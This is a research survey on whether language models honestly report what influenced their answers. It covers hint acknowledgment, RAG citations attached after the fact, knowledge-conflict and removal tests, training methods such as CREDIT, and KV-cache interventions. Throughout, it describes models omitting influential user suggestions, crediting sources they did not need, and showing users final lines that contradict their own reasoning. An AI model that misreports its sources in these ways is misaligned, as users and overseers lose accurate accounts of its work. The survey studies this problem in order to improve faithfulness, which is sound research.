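Whether a hint helps or harms may matter more than how trivial it is. Cornish and Rogers (2025), whose study Young summarises, gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A model that behaved this way in conversation would flag a bad document but use a good one without mentioning it, so the user would overestimate how much of the answer came from training.

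### Citations attached after the answer

The opposite error is to credit a document the answer didn't need. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that recalls from its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that supports this. They call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct because the document supports the statement, but it isn't faithful because the document had no causal effect on the statement. A model that only matches words might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, which would be neither correct nor faithful.

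Their test used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model normally predicts which documents to cite, writes an answer without citations and then writes a version with them. The researchers took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. Among the new answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent when the passage was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

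In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and compared each result with a run that had no planted words. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

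For passages the model had retrieved but not cited, it followed the planted words in 9.1 to 14.8 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and in 2.9 per cent on a set based on web pages. Comparing results with and without the planted words matters most for passages the answer already cites elsewhere. If any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90 per cent with the planted words but 100 per cent without them, so the high rate doesn't show that planting had an effect. Wallat and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their 55 per cent is hard to interpret.

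Rewarding correct answers didn't measurably improve the citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on the web-based questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller improvement.

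These tests show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. They don't show that the answer came from training, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could also be following instructions, since the prompt limits it to answering from the passages and the planted words are in the passage it cites. That reading doesn't fit the Batman case well, because "Heath Ledger plays the" is an unfinished sentence that supports no answer.

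### Changing the fact in the documents

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) combined the citation test with a knowledge conflict to find out whether a cited answer came from training. The researchers took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in every passage and asked again. They counted a claim as remembered if the model still gave the original number.

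Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the classifiable claims came from the model's memory rather than from the passages. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages, so their citations did not show whether they had used the documents.

The rates depend on how the researchers edited the text. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original date in 4.6 per cent of cases when they moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3 per cent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the experiment left titles unedited, so a model could read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and seem to have remembered it. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

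The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, often handled the edited passages well. In about a quarter of its records, it gave both the number from the passage and the number from its training, and wrote that the passage seemed wrong, which showed the user where each number came from. It could do this because the two numbers visibly disagreed, which seldom happens when a document is accurate and its subject is well known.

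The substitution test counts only cases in which the model's memory overrides a contradiction, so it misses most cases in which memory and the passages supply the same answer. Without any passages, Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number for 220 of 425 claims. When the passages contradicted that number, the model kept it for only 29 of the 220. With the original, accurate passages, a citation for any of the 220 would credit text the model didn't need to give the number. By that standard, about half of the claims were open to false attribution, whereas this model's rate on the substitution test was 8.2 per cent.

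People usually verify a citation by checking that the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that an automatic support checker did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from the rest. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, which may be true of ordinary documents but can't explain this result. For Qwen2.5 7B, the edited passages never contained the remembered number, so the checker must also have missed plain contradictions.

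### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Models omit context in one kind of experiment and over-credit it in the other partly because the prompts differ. Young's prompt asks for one option and doesn't ask for sources. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt requires exactly one passage number after every sentence and allows only "I don't know" as an alternative. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from its weights should cite itself or leave the citation out, but a prompt like this permits neither. The same chatbot could therefore adopt a user's suggestion without mentioning it and, a sentence later, cite a web page for a fact it would have given without it.

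A higher acknowledgment rate is also not necessarily an improvement. Hint experiments count only the answers that switched, so a model that credited every hint in its prompt would score 100 per cent, even if some of those hints pointed to answers it would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scoring omissions and false attributions together.

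## Removal experiments: does the model name what changed its answer?

To score omissions and false attributions together, researchers need to know whether each answer depended on the information in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues test this by removing the information and asking again. They also ask the model what its answer relied on and let it reply "none", so a wrong report can't be blamed on a prompt that didn't request a source or one that required a citation after every sentence.

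### The influence test

The researchers ask the model a question and include information that points to a known answer, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They record the model's answer, then ask the question alone four times. They call these four answers counterfactual because they show how the model would have answered without the information.

If the model gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four counterfactual answers matches it, the information counts as influential. If three or four match, the information counts as non-influential, because the model usually gives that answer anyway. If two match, the researchers leave the case unscored. The table applies the rule to an invented question, "What is the capital of Australia?"

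| Suggestion | Answer with it | Four answers without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra | influential (1 match) |
| Canberra | Canberra | Canberra, Canberra, Canberra, Sydney | non-influential (3 matches) |
| Sydney | Sydney | Canberra, Sydney, Sydney, Canberra | unscored (2 matches) |
| Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne, Melbourne, Melbourne, Melbourne | non-influential (suggestion not adopted) |

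The rule misses cases like the last row, where the user's "Sydney" apparently changed the answer by making the model reconsider and reach the right one. It counts a change only when the model adopts the answer that the information pointed to. The third row matters less in practice, since only about 1 to 6 per cent of user suggestions went unscored. The researchers also estimated that four fresh counterfactual answers would lead to the same label 97 to 98 per cent of the time.

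The model must end its reply with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and names any supplied information its answer depends on, or says "none" if it answered from its own knowledge. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judges whether that line credits the suggestion. Two people labelled a sample of these lines and agreed with Gemini on 98 and 94 per cent of them.

### Balanced accuracy and the frontier models

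The researchers put 1,708 questions to eleven models they class as frontier, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About half the questions were ordinary trivia, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

Plain accuracy would be a poor score here because most suggestions make no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 was influenced in only 126 of more than 3,400 responses, so it could have been right about 96 per cent of the time by always writing "none". Balanced accuracy prevents this by giving the two kinds of case equal weight:

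BA = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions left uncredited)

A model that never credits the suggestion scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, and so does one that always credits it or decides at random. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of influential suggestions and 65 per cent of non-influential ones, while GPT-5.5 credited 55 and 23 per cent:

GPT-5 mini: ½ × (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53

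GPT-5.5: ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66

GPT-5 mini omitted fewer influences than GPT-5.5, but it credited suggestions almost regardless of whether they had influenced its answer. Influential suggestions were also rare. Judging from the published rates, only about one in ten of the suggestions GPT-5 mini credited had changed its answer, compared with about one in six for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Influential cases | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
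|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 396 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and nine of them credited only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. The researchers also checked the rest of the text in a sample of replies whose last line named nothing, and found a disclosure of the influence in at most 3 per cent of the influential cases.

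These scores mostly describe how models behave on misconceptions, because wrong suggestions influenced the frontier models on only 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of the trivia questions, compared with 3.1 to 11.8 per cent of the misconception questions from TruthfulQA. The wording of the instruction could also partly explain the low scores, since a model might not count a suggestion it merely considered as something its answer "depends on". The researchers tried a stricter instruction that spelled out the removal criterion, but only on open models. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, still credited only about one in five influential suggestions. The larger Qwen3-14B credited 78 to 97 per cent of influential suggestions, depending on the set of questions, but it also credited 44 to 46 per cent of those that had no influence, and it scored no better than before.

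Users more often ask about a source after they have read the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested this with reasoning questions and a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert. The sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the researchers then asked for an explanation in a separate turn, three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. Even if the models gave all those credits for answers that the sentence had changed, the first three disclosed its influence in at most about 3 per cent of changed answers, and the fourth in at most about 10 per cent.

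How well a model reports its sources also depends on where the information appears. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8 per cent of the user suggestions that influenced its answers, and scored 0.53. When the system prompt contained an answer key marked as being for grading only, the model credited the key in 92 per cent of the cases where it was influential and never otherwise, and scored 0.96. When the system prompt gave the same kind of answer in a neutral note, the model credited the note almost every time, whether or not it was influential, and scored 0.52. A good score on one kind of source is therefore little reason to trust the same model's reports about another.

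### Training the last line

Zhou and colleagues also used the removal test to train models, in a method they call CREDIT. The model first answers thousands of questions that each come with a piece of information, and ends each reply with a line stating what it relied on. The researchers then run the removal test on each reply, using the model's own counterfactual answers, and drop the unscored cases.

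They then keep the reasoning and the answer and replace only the last line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds, "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the new line is "RELIED ON: none". They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the corrected replies. No person has to label the examples. Qwen3-8B was trained on 27,498 of them, covering user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from a search tool and answers from another AI system.

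The table shows four open models before and after training, on user suggestions attached to 105 trivia questions that the training had not included.

| Model | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
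| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

Two of the models made more false attributions after training, but omissions fell by much more. On the 1,708 questions that the frontier models answered, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. That comparison somewhat favors CREDIT, because the frontier models only received an instruction, while the others were trained for the task.

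A more serious reservation is that a simple rule does almost as well overall. The rule is to credit the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, and it scores 0.76 to 0.89. It works because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But users can already see whether the answer agrees with their suggestion, and the rule is little help when they are right. On correct suggestions it scored 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, while their own statements after training scored 0.72 to 0.83. Among all answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule can only score 0.50, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. The trained statements therefore give users some information about whether the model would have reached the same answer without the suggestion.

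### Which part of the training matters

A model might improve simply by learning to write a tidy attribution line. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same replies but shuffled the last lines among them. The model scored 0.50, so the improvement depends on matching each line to the measured influence. The measurements needn't be very precise, since the model still reached 0.83 with labels based on one counterfactual answer instead of four.

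Zhou and colleagues also tested verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model on reasoning that mentions the influence of a cue. The method comes from *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025). In Zhou and colleagues' version, the reasoning for each influenced answer contained the sentence "The user suggested X, and that suggestion is shaping my answer here". In its reasoning, the trained model credited 80 per cent of influential suggestions and 32 per cent of non-influential ones with shaping its answer, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. In its final line it credited no suggestions, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

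The model might have learned to write "none" from its training data, because the researchers had left the original last lines in place and 59 per cent of those in the influential examples were "none". But when they repeated the training without letting that line affect the weights, the reasoning still scored 0.73 and the final line still credited none of the 52 influential suggestions. A developer who trains a model to be candid in its reasoning therefore can't assume that the answer users see will be as candid.

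Training on the attribution line alone failed for a different reason. The model learned to write the line but stopped giving a final answer in 109 of 120 test responses. Training on the answer and the line, without the reasoning, scored 0.88, at least as high as training on everything.

### Where the trained model still fails

After CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses, which covered user suggestions and five other kinds of information. Annotators examined 50 omissions and 50 false attributions. In 32 of the omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. For example, it was asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. Without a suggestion, it answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that wrong answer and reported relying on nothing.

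In nearly all the false attributions, the model instead credited information that it didn't need. When asked how many houses a game of Monopoly contains, it answered 32 every time, with or without the user's suggestion of 32. Yet it reported that it would not have given that answer without the suggestion. Among answers that agreed with the information but were not influenced by it, such errors were more common when the model was less certain. They occurred in 40 per cent of cases where three of the four counterfactual answers matched, and in 16 per cent where all four did.

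The reasoning and the final line can also contradict each other. When asked whom Ramón Mercader assassinated, in a prompt with a tag giving Fidel Castro as the verified answer, the model answered "Fidel Castro" instead of Leon Trotsky. Its reasoning ended with a draft of the final line that correctly credited the tag, but the final line shown to the user said "none". Among responses whose reasoning contained such a draft, the final line contradicted it 2 per cent of the time before training and 26 per cent afterwards. CREDIT corrects only the final line, which probably explains much of the increase.

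CREDIT failed most clearly on notes in the system prompt, which its training didn't include. Qwen3-8B's score on them barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.63. When a neutral note stated a wrong answer, the trained model gave the right answer only 1 per cent of the time, yet it credited the note in only 2 per cent of the cases where the note influenced its answer. Adding system prompts to the list of sources in the instruction hardly helped. This matters because users usually can't see the system prompt, so they can't compare the answer with it.

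Results were better for some other sources that were not included in the training. With tags like the one about Castro, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.75, although the gain shrank to 0.04 when the researchers reworded the tag. This kind of transfer seems to require training on several types of information. A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting search results, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. In a separate check, it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 search results that had changed its answer.

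Prompts with two conflicting sources were also difficult. The researchers paired a user's suggestion with a search result, for example, and removed one at a time to see which had influenced the answer. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score on these prompts from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the influential source was another AI system's answer, both trained Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 per cent of cases. A chatbot that has read several documents may therefore report some kinds of source much more reliably than others.

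### What other training methods reward

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps another model, called a simulator, predict what the original model would do in a slightly different case. The simulator sees the reasoning that the original model wrote for a question with a cue and predicts its answer to the same question without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as a good example. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers train it to prefer the rewritten version.

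In one example, a woman who ate her husband's last donut asks whether she was wrong and suggests that she wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B concluded that the matter was minor. After training, her suggestion still influenced the model and it gave the same answer, but its reasoning now showed that influence. It reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

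On one set of questions, the simulator caught 87 per cent of influenced answers after training, up from 12 per cent, and raised false alarms less than 3 per cent of the time. But the gain varied widely with the kind of change. On some measures it was about 35 points for cues and only 2 for more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". Training also did little for cues that argued against an option, where the score rose from 53 to 57. In the paper's comparison, the method gained 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning gained 5, but it too trains the reasoning and doesn't establish what the user will read in the final answer.

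Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a more direct reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the answer changes. The model then explains its answer. It earns a point if it mentions the insertion when the answer changed, or leaves it out when the answer stayed the same. In their example, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model judges that he wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" makes the model decide that he wants to take credit, its explanation should mention that word.

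The researchers measured success as the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0, and one that mentions it exactly when it changed the answer scores 1. With inserted words, training raised the score to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The scores for user hints are higher, 0.664 and 0.607, but the paper reports the same pair for a different kind of training, so one pair may be a copying error. That other training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but their explanations were still generic and didn't mention the insertion. Similarly, the effect of verbalization fine-tuning didn't carry over to the final answer.

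This reward works only if the examples are balanced. Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of influential and non-influential insertions, so a model that never mentioned them would earn half the points. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar reward without balancing and got a final score of 0.51. About 79 per cent of their training responses were non-influential, so the model could earn most of the reward by crediting nothing. Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about the original method, because their version also differed from it in other ways.

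In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models to write a confession after the answer. The reader receives the confession separately from the reasoning, which avoids one weakness of methods that train the reasoning. But according to Zhou and colleagues, this work doesn't remove information to test what influenced an answer, and it doesn't test for false attributions. Its results therefore can't show whether a model that confesses to using a source would have given the same answer without it.

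### Reports that track the model's own behaviour

Training also changes how the model answers questions. Cheah and colleagues measured influence once, before training, so some of their labels may have been out of date by the end. A model could then learn to report accurately what influenced its answers before training, rather than what influences them now.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by asking how the answer would change if the hint were removed, a question that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had also used for training. They trained Qwen3-8B on labels from its original version and penalised it for drifting from its original answers. Some answers changed anyway. When the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's reports matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for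 moral judgments and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, the reports matched the old labels better. Fixed labels can therefore remain useful if the model's behaviour stays close to what it was when the researchers made them.

Most of this training uses planted cues, so it might not help with the less obvious causes of everyday answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such causes in real user conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They then trained models to predict whether edits like this would change their behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new conversations and on planted hints, even though the training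 had included no planted hints.

A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without inspecting its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. They note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* did find an advantage for self-prediction with hints, so the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict the suggested answer's influence fairly well from the question and that answer alone. A trained report may therefore be an educated guess about which questions the model can answer unaided, which can be useful even if it doesn't record what happened.

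### Running the test by hand

A user can run the removal test on a chatbot without access to its weights. Suppose a user uploads a history of their town and asks when the town hall opened. The chatbot answers 1887 and, when asked how it knows, claims to have learned this in training. The user can then open a new chat without the file, switch off memory and custom instructions, and ask, "When did the town hall in [town] open?" Web search should also be off, since it might retrieve the same history. Each repeat needs a new chat, because otherwise the previous answer would be in the context.

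If at most one of four answers is 1887, the original answer very probably depended on something the user removed, and the chatbot's report was wrong. If three or four are 1887, the chatbot didn't need the file. The test works only if the question makes sense without the file and doesn't contain the answer, since asking "Wasn't it 1887?" would put the suggestion back into the context.

The user should also decide beforehand what counts as the same answer. Even in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the automatic judge sometimes counted "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers, and so labelled a suggestion influential when the model gave essentially the same answer without it. For a longer reply, it helps to pick one specific claim and count how often it reappears.

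One rerun can mislead because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a model gives 1887 in 70 per cent of new chats without the file, a single rerun has a 30 per cent chance of producing another date and making the file look necessary. With four reruns, the chance of at most one match is

0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.08

The extra reruns matter less when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Zhou and colleagues found that one rerun reproduced their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is optimistic because that rerun was one of the four used to set each label. Repeating the original question with the file in place also helps, since the first answer may have been unusual. Karvonen and colleagues compare rates this way, using 30 responses for each version in their main tests.

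Removing everything at once shows only that something in the removed material mattered. To find out what, the user can leave out one item at a time, keeping the rest, and run each version several times. This quickly becomes laborious, and it can miss items that matter only in combination. The user normally can't remove the company's system prompt, so an answer that stays the same in every rerun may come from that prompt rather than from training.

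As with the Paris document, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the file. In one response that Zhou and colleagues describe, the model didn't recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in a question and reasoned that it would go with the search result. Without the search result, it gave the same answer three times out of four. The test correctly classed the search result as non-influential, but the model seems to have relied on the search result in that response.

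## Experiments inside the model: what it consults when asked for its source

The removal test can show that an answer depended on a document, but not what a model bases its report on when it names that document as its source. A model that has answered "Tokyo" and reports "context" might have looked at the document again, inferred the source from the fact that it would never call Tokyo the capital of France unprompted, or used information stored in its KV cache while it was answering. Afendulev and colleagues tried to find out which by altering the cache after the model had answered and before they asked for the source.

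### What each explanation predicts

If the model rereads the document when asked for its source, changing the document after the answer should change its report. For example, if a sentence about Canada replaced the one about Tokyo, the model would find no match for its answer and report "knowledge".

In the unedited runs, the models credited "Paris" to the document after reading about France and to their own knowledge after reading about Canada. These results count against the idea that a model reports its source only by judging its answer against what it learned in training. By that method, "Tokyo" must have come from the document because it clashes with the model's knowledge, while "Paris" could be the model's own, and the same answer should lead to the same report whatever the document says. A model could still combine judging with rereading, though.

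The remaining explanation is that earlier processing left a trace of the source in the cache entries for the question and the answer. If so, replacing those entries should change the model's report of its source, even if every word of the conversation stays the same.

The researchers tested a small model (7 or 8 billion parameters) and a larger one (32 billion) from each of two families, OLMo and Qwen3. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so that entries from one run would fit into another at the same positions. The researchers recorded the source report as "context" or "knowledge", whichever had the higher probability. This matched the model's freely written reply in at least 99.6 per cent of cases.

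### Changing the document after the answer

In the simplest intervention, the model reads a document that gives Tokyo as the capital of France and answers "Tokyo". The researchers then delete the document's entries from the cache, or replace them with those for the sentence about Canada, and leave the question and answer unchanged. No report changed in any of the four models, which still reported "context" even when the only document left to attend to was about Ottawa.

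The opposite edit had no effect either. After a model had answered "Paris" with the Canada sentence in front of it, the researchers replaced that sentence with the one about France, which states the answer. The model still reported "knowledge". The models could read the substitutes, since they could quote the new document in every run. Deletion is a less clean test, because Qwen3 32B sometimes reconstructed the deleted sentence from its own answer when the researchers asked it to repeat the document.

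Longer documents gave nearly the same result. With Wikipedia paragraphs, the models still reported "context" in 98.4 to 100 per cent of runs after the researchers deleted or replaced a false paragraph.

This doesn't mean a chatbot can remember a file that has dropped out of a conversation. The researchers kept the old entries for the question and answer, which the model had computed with the document present. If a product's software removes a file and processes the remaining text again, the model computes new entries that contain no trace of the file.

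### Transplanting the question and answer

The researchers next left the document unchanged and replaced the entries for the question and answer. They used the two runs in which the model answered "Paris", one after reading about France (the donor) and one after reading about Canada (the recipient). They copied the donor's keys and values for the question and answer into the recipient, then asked for the source.

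The recipient now reports "context" instead of "knowledge", though its text is unchanged and its document is still about Canada. In the reverse transplant, a model with the France sentence in its prompt reports "knowledge". Every report matched the donor's, in both directions and in all four models. When the donor's document was of the same kind as the recipient's, no report changed. With Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2 to 100 per cent of reports matched the donor's.

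This is the strongest result in the paper because it also rules out a combination of rereading and judging. The transplant doesn't change the document, the answer or the weights, so a method that used only those would give the same report before and after it.

The table compares these edits with transplants of only the question's entries. The neutral document in some of these runs was "Snow melted slowly on the hills."

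| Edit after the answer | OLMo 7B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document deleted or replaced: report changes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Question and answer transplanted: report follows donor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Question only, "Paris" with France document: becomes "knowledge" | 80.2% | 100% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Question only, "Paris" with snow document: becomes "context" | 97.4% | 100% | 73.3% | 100% |
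| Question only, "Tokyo" with Tokyo document: becomes "knowledge" | 90.4% | 100% | 68.3% | 25.8% |

In the last row, the model attributes "Tokyo" to its own knowledge even though the sentence about Tokyo is still in the context. A model that checked the answer against its knowledge would attribute it to the document instead. In 97.2 per cent of these runs, Qwen3 8B made the false report but could still correctly read "Tokyo" from the document when asked.

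Transplanting the answer's entries alone changed only 0 to 3 per cent of reports in three of the models, on pairs with identical wording. The trace could still record how the model answered, even if it forms before the answer's text, because what the researchers count as the question includes the last token before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word. The question's entries could therefore reflect what the model found in the document, which source it chose, or both.

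### Steering the report

A transplant replaces a great many numbers at once and doesn't show which of them matter. On the two smaller models, the researchers looked for a direction in the stored values, much as others had looked for directions that control the choice of source. They compared runs that had a true document with runs that had an irrelevant one:

d(ℓ, s) = mean over facts i of [V̄_true(ℓ, s, i) − V̄_irrelevant(ℓ, s, i)]

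Here ℓ is a layer and s is a span of text, either the question or the answer. V̄_true(ℓ, s, i) is the average of the value vectors that the model stores at that layer for the tokens in that span, after reading the true document for fact i. V̄_irrelevant is the same average after an irrelevant document. The mean of the differences is d, and each layer and span has its own. The researchers then changed the value V of every token in both spans:

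V′ = V ± α d(ℓ, s)

Adding d moves the stored values towards the state that a supporting document produces, and subtracting d moves them away from it. The number α sets the size of the change, which at α = 1 is as large as the average difference between the two kinds of run. The researchers recorded the values before asking any source question. They tested each direction on kinds of fact that they hadn't used to fit it. For example, they fitted a direction on capitals and chemical symbols, then tested it on authors and painters.

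The table shows the share of reports that changed, with OLMo 7B first and Qwen3 8B second.

| Document and intended change | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada sentence, to "context" | 42.6% / 4.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Snow sentence, to "context" | 12.8% / 0% | 88.5% / 2.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Tokyo sentence, to "knowledge" | 0% / 12.5% | 60.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| France sentence, to "knowledge" | 0% / 0% | 46.6% / 96.6% | 98.9% / 100% |

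Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1 per cent of reports at these strengths. Where the researchers checked, the edit also left the model's ability to recall the conversation intact. With the Tokyo sentence at α = 3, both models could still repeat their answer and quote the document in every run, yet they reported "knowledge" as the source.

When the steering was only as large as the difference that documents normally make (left-hand column), most reports did not change. Changing them reliably took steering two or three times as large, which probably puts the model in a state that no document would produce. The steering therefore shows that these values can change a report, but not that ordinary reports depend on them.

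### Copying only part of the trace

The researchers dealt with this by going back to the transplant and using only amounts that occur in unedited runs. They copied the donor's entries but held them at the recipient's original position along the fitted direction, an edit they call a clamp. For a value vector, it is

v_clamp = v_D − (v_D · u)u + (v_R · u)u

where v_D is the donor's vector, v_R is the recipient's, and u is the fitted direction scaled to length 1. The product v · u measures how far a vector extends along u. The formula thus takes the donor's vector, removes its component along u and puts the recipient's component in its place. The keys needed a rotation that preserves their length, because simply adding to them had changed reports even along random directions.

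If the fitted directions carry the source trace, this clamp should block the transplant. The clamp did so almost entirely, cutting the share of reports that followed the donor from 100 per cent in both models to 1.1 per cent in OLMo 7B and 0 per cent in Qwen3 8B. Clamping other directions, chosen to account for a similar share of the difference between donor and recipient, left 100 per cent of reports following the donor in OLMo and 94.7 per cent in Qwen.

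In the reverse test, the researchers copied only the donor's components along the fitted directions and left the rest of the recipient's entries unchanged. This changed 97.9 per cent of reports in OLMo and all of them in Qwen, without amplification. These components make up only about 12 to 16 per cent of the squared difference between the two runs' values and 25 to 36 per cent of that between their keys, so most of the difference between the two caches has little to do with the report.

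Copying only the value components changed every "knowledge" report to "context", but changed only 2.1 per cent of "context" reports to "knowledge" in OLMo and 31.6 per cent in Qwen. For the rest, the keys had to change too. Keys affect which entries a later token attends to, so the model may have to stop attending to some entries before it stops reporting the document as its source. The paper does not settle what roles keys and values play.

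### Steering while the model answers

The experiments described so far take place after the answer is complete. Afendulev and colleagues also applied the same value directions, at α = 2, while the models were reading the question and writing the answer. As in the conflict experiments, the document always contained a false value. To make the test harder, the researchers used prompts that opposed the steering. When they steered towards memory, they told the model to use the document, and when they steered towards the document, they warned the model that the document might be wrong.

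Steering towards memory changed 71 per cent of OLMo's answers and 51 per cent of Qwen's from the document's value to the remembered one. Steering towards the document changed 85 per cent of OLMo's answers and 73 per cent of Qwen's the other way. Steering in random directions moved OLMo towards the document in 24 per cent of runs, but otherwise changed at most 4.1 per cent. Some of the 85 per cent may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

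When a model reports where its answer came from, it could plausibly draw on a component that influenced which source it used. The report would then be connected to how the model produced the answer, whereas rereading the conversation would only allow a comparison of texts. The evidence for this connection is indirect, because changing the component can affect both the choice of source and the report even if the report is not a record of that choice.

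### Available evidence or actual use

The trace might record that the model used the document, or only that the document contained the answer. For "Tokyo", both are true. For "Paris" with the France sentence, the document contained the answer, but the model may not have used it. If the trace records only that the answer was in the document, a report of "context" doesn't show whether the model needed the document.

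The direction d can't settle this, because a true document differs from an irrelevant one in both respects. The researchers therefore fitted another direction with the false document in place throughout. They changed only the instruction, so that the model answered "Tokyo" under one version and "Paris" under the other, and then subtracted the effect of the same change with an irrelevant document. Subtracting this direction from the answer's values at α = 3 removed "context" reports about the Tokyo sentence in 72.1 per cent of OLMo's runs and all of Qwen's. The direction was much less effective at creating such reports, doing so in at most 2.5 per cent of Qwen's runs. This comparison also has a confound, because the two answers contain different words and the direction may partly encode the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris".

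A larger limitation is that the researchers kept only runs with the expected answer and the expected report, so they never examined a report that was wrong to begin with. The experiments therefore can't show whether a chatbot that credits the wrong source has a misleading trace or has an accurate one that it doesn't use. A report can also depend on a trace and still be inaccurate (frontier models did poorly at reporting the influence of user suggestions).

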